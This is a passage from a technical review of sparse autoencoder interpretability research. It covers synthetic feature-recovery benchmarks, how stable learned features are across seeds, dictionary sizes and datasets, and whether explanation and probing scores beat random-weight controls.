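In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger benchmark with several properties they expect real features to have. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average and very uneven frequencies. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child is active only if its parent is, and children of the same parent are never active together. The benchmark also includes weaker correlations between features.

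One study tested five types of SAE on synthetic data, treating each unit as a detector for its closest true feature. It scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the unit is active) and recall (how often the unit is active when the feature is present). A perfect score is 1. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, a standard method for learning a detector from labelled examples, reached 0.97 on the most common features. A linear detector can therefore identify these features well, but no SAE did as well without labels.

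The SAEs had only 4,096 units, too few to represent every feature separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well. The result shows how SAEs perform when they are too small, but not how much of the shortfall would remain if they had a unit for every feature.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little variance, while Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most but recovered the features poorly. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its units one at a time, much like the search through random directions described above. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, which increases interference, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

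Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the conditions systematically. They generated 16 datasets in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 features, an average of 60 active, and frequencies ranging from equal to very uneven. SAEs generally did well with fewer features and more equal frequencies, and much worse otherwise. This table gives the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, for equal frequencies:

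| True features | SAE with L1 penalty | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The last TopK score is close to the chance level of about 0.15. Choi and colleagues suggest that such differences between datasets may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether SAEs recover true features.

They also tested a method that replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each vector, as older dictionary-learning methods do. It then re-estimates the strengths of the chosen units without the L1 penalty and discourages similar units from being active together. This method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 datasets, so the data contained enough information to identify them. The SAE's encoder was part of the problem. With 3,072 features, the SAE with an L1 penalty had learned almost the right directions,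 but its strengths correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Optimising the strengths for the same dictionary raised this to 0.98. With 12,288 features, the directions were wrong and optimisation barely helped. A more thorough search for active units doesn't always improve results, since Matching Pursuit SAEs recovered the features poorly.

The evidence on TopK SAEs is inconsistent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK recovered more features because its strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also call its lead an artifact of the simple data, because on a language model TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with randomly fixed parts. But those comparisons can't measure recovery, and the lead persisted on more complex data. When they ran SynthSAEBench with an L0 of 20, TopK had an average best match of 0.64, against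 0.31 to 0.44 for the other types. But TopK failed on Choi and colleagues' data with 16 features per dimension, after recovering 99.9% of features with 32 per dimension in the original experiment. The number of features per dimension can't explain both results, and it would be premature to prefer TopK based on either.

### How far the results carry over to language models

All these tests assume the hypothesis behind SAEs, that activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a successful test as evidence of recovery for the chosen kind of data. Recovering 99.9% of the features shows that an SAE can find sparse features that a researcher has put in the data, but not that a language model has any, since a TopK SAE gives sparse strengths on any data.

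Failing a synthetic test is more informative than passing one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test, meaning that if a method fails when its main assumption is true by construction, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a real model. They also argue that SAEs' difficulties can't all be due to that assumption being wrong.

This argument requires the synthetic data to be no harder than real activations in other respects. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features occur independently, unlike those in real networks, and argue that more realistic data would only be more difficult. That is doubtful, because their data have unusually strong interference. Suppose an encoder judges whether a feature is present from how far the vector extends in the feature's direction. Every other active feature adds some error. For random directions and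 strengths of 1, the typical error is

√(number of active features / number of dimensions)

With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, this error is 0.45, and about 40 of the inactive features look at least as strong as a typical active one. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, as in SynthSAEBench, the error is 0.21, and inactive features very rarely look that strong. The error would also be 0.21 if Gemma-2-2B had 100 active features in its 2,304 dimensions. A trained encoder can correct for some of this interference, but the original experiment was still harder in this respect than a language model may be. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that explaining 71% of the variance does not guarantee recovery of the features, but much weaker evidence that SAEs miss over 90% of the features in a language model.

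Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of correlation or depth of hierarchy to simulate. Real networks may also have kinds of structure that no one has thought to include. *SynthSAEBench* leaves out curved representations, for example, while *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) simulates features confined to a low-dimensional subspace, which SAEs can fail to recover individually. A method that succeeds across many plausible settings, as Choi and colleagues' did, is a better candidate for real models than one that works only in a particular setting. Even so, their method's results on real models were less consistent than its synthetic scores would suggest. Choi and colleagues say this may be because real models have more features, more uneven feature frequencies and departures from sparse linear structure.

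Synthetic data can also test the scores that researchers use on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared several common benchmark scores with the true quality of the features. One score, which measures how well deleting units removes an unwanted association from a classifier, was higher for worse SAEs when many units were deleted. Chanin could not test scores for written descriptions, because the synthetic features are random directions with no meaning to describe. Recovering features from synthetic data is therefore no evidence that learned features are interpretable.

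## Retraining with a different seed, dictionary size or dataset

On a real language model, researchers can check an SAE by training a second one and comparing the two. If the model had one definite set of features and SAEs found it, the two dictionaries would agree. When they disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, or no single right answer exists. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two runs of the same method can make the same mistake. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, for example, setting L0 too low made SAEs mix correlated features in a predictable way.

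### Matching features between fits

The units of an SAE have no natural order, so unit 12 in one SAE may correspond to unit 9,000 in another. Most researchers compare units by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and count two units as a match if the similarity is at least 0.7. In many-to-one matching, a unit has a match if any unit in the other SAE is similar enough, so several units can match the same one. In one-to-one matching, each unit can be paired with only one unit in the other SAE, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

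Paulo and Belrose (2026) use a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They pair the units once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings match it to the same unit and both similarities are at least 0.7.

The choice between one-to-one and many-to-one matching makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that it left the share of matched features essentially unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that 97.8% of the features chosen by either rule were chosen by both. Chance matches are not a concern either, because among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected number with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to a given direction is below 10⁻⁷⁰.

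The similarity threshold matters more. At 0.7, a unit that points halfway between two perpendicular features matches a unit for either one, since its cosine similarity to each is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

Features from different SAEs can also match because the SAEs started from the same weights. These random starting weights depend on a number called the seed, and some units stay close to them during training. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They think this probably helped another group match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

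### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 units on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE and changed only the seed. Two of the SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 units on an MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs produced matches for some of the unmatched features. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the researchers added SAEs, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that fell to zero. Some features might therefore never reappear, no matter how many SAEs are trained.

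Many unmatched features still had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description distinguished active from inactive examples with 87% accuracy. The feature it was paired with in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. So a single SAE misses features that people would recognise, and counting its interpretable units doesn't give the number of interpretable features in the layer.

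The SAEs agreed less when they had more units or more active units, and agreed more after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement, but they used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the training loss. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than a list of the features a model really uses.

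### Feature splitting and absorption

Changing the dictionary size can change what the features mean. In feature splitting, several narrower units in a larger SAE replace one broad unit from a smaller SAE. Peng and colleagues give an example from SAEs trained on a text-embedding model. In the 512-unit SAE, one unit was active on nearly all words beginning with "a". In the 2,048-unit SAE, the most similar unit was active on only 24% of words beginning with "ab", and a separate unit was active on most "ab" words.

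Feature absorption happens within a single dictionary. A unit for words beginning with "L" may be inactive on "lion" because a more specific unit for "lion" also supplies the "L" direction. This is the negative β case of the identity for parents and children. The general unit has exceptions that its description doesn't mention. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason why seeds disagree, because longer training increases absorption but made their SAEs agree more.

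Leask and colleagues studied the effect of size by moving units from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some of the larger SAE's units can replace similar units in the smaller one. Others improve the reconstruction when added, which shows that the smaller SAE was missing information. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post on the method, also describes both kinds of unit.

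To test whether the larger SAE's units were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on its decoder directions. Many of these directions were combinations of units like those in a smaller SAE, as with the "Einstein" unit. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, describing the units of small SAEs as mixtures of units from their largest one. For example, a unit for "transform" in a 4,096-unit SAE combined mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Since researchers have described large-SAE units with small-SAE units and vice versa, a successful decomposition doesn't by itself show which dictionary is more basic.

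### Stable and unstable features

Two runs can show how many features match, but not how often a particular feature would reappear. To estimate this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a different seed for each. Each SAE had 16,384 units, with 64 active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match.

The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Two runs would therefore share about 75% of their features, although only about half of all features appear in nearly every run.

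Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling. A typical description was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable features more often marked phrases, grammatical roles or topics.

Gerasimov and colleagues then deleted features from the reconstruction, removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency. Deleting stable features still reduced explained variance far more. It also harmed GPT-2's predictions more when the reconstruction replaced the model's own activation vectors. This is partly expected, because training minimises reconstruction error. Features that barely affect the error are only loosely determined, so different runs can learn different versions of them. Seed dependence is therefore a bigger problem for a claim about the number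 of features than for a claim about how much of the activity a sparse dictionary can explain.

### Agreement on a subspace

The unstable features were not random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills and gives less weight to dimensions the set barely extends into. Unstable features filled about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable features filled about 80%. The main dimensions filled by the unstable features of one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs, so different SAEs seemed to describe the same region with different sets of directions.

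A synthetic test showed how this could happen. Each data vector was the sum of eight of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the learned features for the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs. As with the dates arranged in a circle, no single set of directions in the plane was correct, so SAEs with different seeds learned different ones.

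In this test, however, the 20 features in the plane were real. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of them by subtracting the stable features from the vectors and clustering what remained, although this required knowing how many there were. So an unstable feature shows only that the SAE could not determine the features in that region, and the model may still have definite ones there.

The plane is a much simpler case than GPT-2, where an effective rank of 59% to 65% means 450 to 500 dimensions. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would each capture about 60% of the variance in the other, so the overlap between runs is less striking than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one possible cause of instability, without claiming that they explain every unstable feature.

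### Stability depends on the SAE

More training did not remove the unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE had a larger effect:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
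| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |

The most stable SAE may not be the most accurate, because a stronger constraint leaves fewer solutions and can lead every run to the same wrong one. For TopK SAEs, a lower L0 gave more stable features, but some of these may be mixtures caused by an L0 that is too low.

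Stability depends on what the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features became unstable, across a wide range of matching thresholds. The text, architecture and SAE training method were the same, so they alone can't explain the stable features in the trained model. Scores for written explanations of the features distinguished the two networks less reliably, because features from the untrained network could also score highly.

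Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAE training runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. However, some features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that directions found in only a few runs can still help with reconstruction.

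### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of dictionary sizes. They tested whether common features reappear in every larger SAE, as their theorem on dictionaries of limited size predicts. The test used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 units and raising k from 32 to 128 as the size grew.

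They called a feature persistent if it had a one-to-one match in every larger SAE. For three sizes, they also retrained the Gemini SAE with another seed:

| Units | Gemini features matched after a change of seed | Persistent features, Gemini | Persistent features, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 55% | 48% | 39% |

About 70% of the features in the 4,096-unit SAEs were also present in all five larger ones. This is strong evidence that a larger dictionary does not simply replace the features of a smaller one.

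The smallest SAEs show why agreement between seeds isn't enough. With 512 units, two runs shared 92% of their features, but only 59% of the features persisted in larger SAEs. Small dictionaries seem to learn some of the same mixtures with different seeds, and larger dictionaries split them. With 32,768 units, the two percentages were much closer, so a change of seed could account for most of the features that failed to persist.

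Common features were more likely to persist, as the theorem predicts. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 units, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The theorem is not the only possible explanation, because common features also have more training examples, which would help almost any method learn them consistently.

These results come from comparing directions, which can make features look more alike than they are. The "a" unit in the 2,048-unit SAE has nearly the same direction as the "a" unit in the largest SAE, easily passing a threshold of 0.7. But the first was active on 24% of words beginning with "ab" and the second on 95%. When Peng and colleagues compared activity instead, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the share of features that persisted fell from 73% to 60% in the 4,096-unit Gemini SAE and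 from 69% to 66% for Nemotron.

### Broad features that return

The "a" unit also supports Peng and colleagues' prediction that broad features lost in medium-sized dictionaries return in larger ones. In the Gemini SAEs, detection of words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved. The largest SAE had a unit for "a" as well as units for "ab", "ap" and other beginnings.

However, the smaller SAEs also had a lower k. When Peng and colleagues trained them with k = 128, the same as the largest SAE, the dip disappeared. The splitting here seems to have come mainly from too few active units. As with absorption, a low L0 favors combining "a" with "ab" even when the dictionary has room for both.

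Raising k to 128 preserved the broad "a" feature but reduced the share of persistent features, those with matches in larger dictionaries. In the 4,096-unit SAEs, this share fell from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

Broad features for concepts other than letters also survived in large SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested how well single units detected labelled word beginnings, places and biological groups. At every level, from continents to countries and from kingdoms to genera, average detection was best in one of the two largest SAEs. In the largest Gemini SAE, they found 114,762 pairs of units in which the broader unit was usually active whenever the narrower one was. One chain of these pairs went from food to potatoes to hash browns.

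Peng and colleagues compared this growth with k-means clustering on the same texts. As the number of clusters increased, the clusters became smaller throughout, while larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added many rare ones. Part of this contrast arises because k-means clusters can't overlap, so a new cluster can only take texts from existing ones. SAE units can overlap, so a broad unit can remain beside narrower ones. They acknowledge that arithmetic also constrains the SAE results, since the average frequency has to fall if the dictionary grows faster than the SAE's k. The comparison shows that SAEs can add detail without losing broad features, but it doesn't show that those features are basic.

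### Training on different data

An SAE's features might reflect its training texts rather than the structure of the model. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 units on five mixtures of datasets, including one with only Wikipedia-based datasets and one with none. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, depending on the pair of mixtures compared. For directions found by PCA, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%.

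PCA is an easy baseline to beat because, when several of its directions capture similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them freely. The comparison does show that the overall spread of the data doesn't explain the SAE matches. A more informative comparison would be between two SAEs trained on the same mixture with different seeds, since even these would not agree completely. Peng and colleagues don't report one for SAEs of this size, but seed agreement was 87% with 4,096 units and 55% with 32,768. Some of the mismatch between datasets therefore probably comes from the seed. However, some pairs of mixtures shared datasets, which would raise their agreement.

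They also compared the largest SAEs of the two embedding models, matching features by their activity because the models' directions are not comparable. At a correlation threshold of 0.7, the two models appeared to share about 11,000 of the 131,072 features. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 more than doubled that number, to about 27,000.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule to compare SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share of matched features was 2% with 5 million vectors, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million vectors, so an SAE can reconstruct well long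 before its features stabilize.

They also report a looser measure, which requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree on a partner, however dissimilar the two units are. By this measure, 67% of the features already had a counterpart with 5 million vectors. But counterparts could have quite different meanings. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

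Shared starting weights may have inflated this looser figure. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the units have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The study also lacks a second reference SAE trained on 500 million vectors with another seed, so we don't know whether the 29% is close to the highest agreement possible or far below it.

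### Transcoders with up to a million units

If larger dictionaries kept finding more of a model's true features, the number of features shared between seeds should keep rising. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this with pairs of TopK transcoders (k = 64) on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A feature counted as shared if the other run had a unit whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7. The last column gives the share of all activations, counting each time a unit is active on a token.

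| Units | Shared features | Share of units | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 thousand | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65 thousand | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 128 thousand | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256 thousand | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

A dictionary about 32 times as large had little more than twice as many shared features. Except in the largest transcoders, most of the shared features closely copied individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that simply making transcoders larger is unlikely to reveal many more consistent features.

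Incomplete training offers another explanation for the levelling off. In a TopK transcoder with 262 thousand units, features that did not copy a neuron stayed close to their random starting weights. The median similarity between their final and initial encoder weights was 0.48, and the values were spread almost evenly over the whole range. This limits how well two runs can agree. Suppose a unit's final encoder direction has a similarity of c to its starting direction in both runs. Two random starting directions are almost perpendicular, so even if everything the units learned were identical, their similarity would be about

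1 − c²

This falls below 0.7 once c exceeds 0.55. Perhaps two in five of the features that didn't copy neurons had c above 0.55, so they were very unlikely to match.

This problem may be worse in larger transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained theirs on about half a billion tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used. With k fixed, the average unit in a million-unit transcoder is active about a thirtieth as often as one in the smallest transcoder, so it has correspondingly fewer chances to learn. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features did move away from their starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that JumpReLU transcoders have a substantial number of shared features that don't copy neurons. The limit of about 22,000 may therefore result as much from how these TopK transcoders were trained as from the layer itself.

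### Whether the studies conflict

Paulo and Belrose argue that SAEs diverge as they grow, and Peng and colleagues argue that larger SAEs recover more of a fixed set of features, but their measurements differ less than their conclusions. At about 32,000 units, two seeds shared 42% of features in Pythia-160M, 55% in the Gemini embedding model and 30% in the transcoders. The matching rule probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions and the other two studies also required the encoder weights to match.

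In both the Gemini SAEs and the transcoders, the share of features that matched across seeds fell as the dictionary grew, but their number rose. In the Gemini SAEs, the share fell from 92% to 55% between 512 and 32,768 units, while the number rose from 470 to 17,856. In the transcoders, the share fell from 30% to 2%. A paper could describe either result as growing disagreement by reporting the percentage, or as a growing set of shared features by reporting the count.

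The model and layer can matter more than any of these choices. Using the same method throughout, Gerasimov and colleagues found that at most about 4% of features were unstable in the three layers of Gemma-2-2B they tested, for dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 units. Over the same range of sizes, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M and fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. A result from one layer of one model is therefore a poor guide to how stability changes with dictionary size elsewhere.

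The main disagreement is about what would happen with much larger and better-trained dictionaries. In the Gemini SAEs, the number of shared features rose fivefold when the dictionary grew eightfold, from 4,096 to 32,768 units. It rose much more slowly in the transcoders. These experiments differ in the kind of model and dictionary and in the amount of training, so we can't tell from them whether the shared set would eventually stop growing. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on the internal layers of a language model, where most of the pessimistic results come from.

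On current evidence, no single SAE gives a complete list of a model's features, because another run finds recognisable features that it missed. But the common features of a trained model reappear across seeds, dictionary sizes and datasets too often to be accidents of one training run.

### Reporting a count that others can check

Anyone who reports a count of learned features should say how many reappeared, in how many runs, and under what matching rule. For example, in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a TopK transcoder with 256 thousand units and k = 64, and found that about 20,400 units had a match in a second run, with similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. Those units accounted for 20% of activations. The 256 thousand is only the dictionary size, and the 20,400 depends on the transcoder, the runs compared and the matching rule, so neither should be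 reported alone as the number of features in the layer.

At least two runs with different starting weights are needed, and more would separate features that nearly always return from those that return half the time. The runs should also cover several dictionary sizes and values of L0, since a small SAE can learn the same mixtures every time. If the number of recurring features still rises with dictionary size, it is at best a lower bound on the number of reproducible features. Matching features by activity as well as direction would catch cases like the "a" unit, and running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model would show how many matches arise when the model has learned nothing.

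The features that fail to match across runs also belong in the report. A researcher can state what share of the activity these features account for and test whether they span the same subspace in every run. If they do, the subspace's dimension is more reproducible than the number of features one SAE places there.

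## Benchmark scores checked against random controls

A feature can reappear in every training run and still have no meaning that anyone can state. Nobody can read examples for 100,000 units, so researchers use automatic scores to judge whether units are interpretable and useful. Trained SAEs usually score well. But a score of 0.9 is impressive only if an SAE that has learned nothing about the model would score much lower, and several studies have tested whether it would.

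### How explanation scores work

Computing an explanation score takes two language models. The first reads texts that activate a unit, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description such as "sentiment terms". The second, the judge, reads the description and predicts which of several new texts activate the unit. The score measures how often the judge is right.

The judge's task varies. In detection, the judge decides whether any part of a text activates the unit. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a text activate the unit. *DECODE* (2026) uses both and gives 0.5 as the score for guessing. In an older version that takes more computation, the judge predicts how strongly the unit activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Bricken and colleagues used this version, with 540 predictions per unit.

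Guessing can score above 0.5 when most of the test texts don't activate the unit. In *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, the judge sees 14 texts per unit. Ten are random, two are among the unit's strongest examples, and two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations. If none of the random texts activates the unit, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. An accuracy of 0.75 is therefore poor on this test, though it would be fair on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

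### How the choice of texts changes the score

The description depends on which examples the first model reads. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that examples from the whole range of strengths produced descriptions that were too broad, while the strongest examples produced concise, specific ones that missed much of a unit's weaker activity. Testing only on strong examples would hide this omission, so the paper scored each unit on 100 active texts spread evenly over its range of strengths, plus 100 inactive ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which tests units without written descriptions, found accuracy up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of activations than on the weakest.

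The choice of inactive texts matters just as much. Suppose a unit is active only on country names in court citations, which occur in 0.1% of texts, and its description is "legal writing", which fits 2% of texts. On a test with equal numbers of active texts and random inactive ones, the judge accepts all the active texts and about 2% of the others. Its accuracy is 99%, even though the unit is inactive in 19 out of 20 texts that fit the description. If all the inactive texts were legal writing, accuracy would fall to 50%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds a harder test, which takes its inactive texts from those that activate a different unit with a similar direction.

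The layout of test examples can reveal which ones are active. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The active examples were 17-token windows centred on the unit's strongest activation, so the ninth token was always marked, whereas it almost never was in the inactive examples. A rule that checked only the ninth token, without using the description, scored higher than the language-model judges. A high score on these examples is therefore weak evidence that a description is good, although this result doesn't prove that the judges relied on the shortcut.

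*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that such choices account for most of the variation in explanation scores. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same procedure.

Descriptions can also change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons and other directions in BERT, an early language model. The top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a clear theme, but those from another dataset could suggest a different theme for the same neuron. A judge that sees only texts from the original dataset can't detect this difference.

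### Sparse probing and causal editing

Sparse probing starts from a concept that people have labelled, such as whether a text is in French. The researcher finds the k units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a logistic regression to predict the label from those units alone. The score is the regression's accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, the regression is just a threshold on one unit. High accuracy with a small k means a few units carry most of the information about the concept.

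The original probing test in *SAEBench* covers five datasets, and a newer version has 113 tasks. Chanin ran the tests repeatedly on the same SAE to measure how much the scores vary by chance. For single-unit probing, a difference between two SAEs' scores was reliable only if it exceeded 0.035 on the original version or 0.004 on the newer one. For explanation scores based on 1,000 units, the threshold was 0.016.

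Causal editing tests whether changing a few units changes the model's output in the intended way. In a test called RAVEL, a researcher encodes the activation vector for "Paris" with an SAE, replaces some of the unit strengths with those for "Tokyo", and puts the decoded vector back into the model. A separate training step determines which units to swap. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

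An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first rate and about 1 on the second, averaging about 0.5. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo would also score about 0.5. A score of 0.55 is therefore barely better than making no edit. Scores can fall below 0.5 if the SAE reconstructs the vector so badly that the model's other answers change too.

### Language models with random weights

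Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAE scores depend on what the language model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained SAEs on four altered versions of each model:

- **All weights random.** Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaced every weight matrix.
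- **Embeddings kept.** The same noise replaced everything except the learned token embeddings and the matrix that produces the final predictions.
- **Before training.** The model had the weights it started with.
- **Random inputs.** The model kept its trained weights, but each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred, so a word never had the same vector twice.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged descriptions for 100 units from each SAE. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained model and the three versions with random weights overlapped. Only the version with random inputs scored near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models. On the smallest models, the randomised versions had clearly lower explanation scores than the trained ones. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the overall results.

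The units differed more than their scores did. One unit from the untrained 6.9B model was active on the word "trainers" whatever its meaning, in text about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A judge can predict very accurately when such a unit is active, because the description only has to name the word.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens:

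entropy = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the unit's total activity, across its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 if the unit responds to a single token, and log 8 if it responds equally to eight. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more than the current word, but stayed low in the randomised models.

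Entropy and explanation scores together separated the trained model from the randomised ones. In the randomised models, explanation scores tended to fall as entropy rose. The trained model also had units with high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens in a way that a description could predict. High entropy alone does not show that a unit is meaningful, since the version with random inputs had the highest entropy and no interpretable units.

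Bricken and colleagues found a similar difference in 2023 when they shuffled the weights of a one-layer model. Many of the resulting units responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". The rest seemed to respond to arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them. Retraining the SAEs is another way to tell trained models from random ones, since SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights had far fewer features that were stable across training runs.

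### Why random networks give readable units

A network with random weights still receives real text. If its input vectors are sparse sums of features, x = Dz + noise, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The feature directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same. An SAE could therefore find features that were already in the input. Even random embeddings have this kind of structure, because each token always has the same vector and the SAE can give that vector its own unit.

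This may also explain why small models showed a larger gap. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 units per dimension. That makes 32,768 units for Pythia-70M, too few for every token to have its own, and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B, or about five per token.

Random networks might also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small MLP with random weights, then trained SAEs on the outputs. The sparse data was much easier to reconstruct from a few units than the noise before the MLP, but the difference nearly disappeared afterward. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know which mechanism matters more in a full transformer. Either way, Deng and colleagues' comparison with Gaussian noise is not enough to show that sparsity in later layers comes from training. A copy of the model with random weights is a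 better control for that claim.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues made the language model random and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse. Besides their synthetic study, in which good reconstruction hid poor recovery, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts of the SAE held at random values. They used three controls:

- **Frozen decoder.** The unit directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
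- **Frozen encoder.** Each unit responds to a random direction in the activation vector. Only its threshold and its decoder direction can change.
- **Decoder near its start.** Each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

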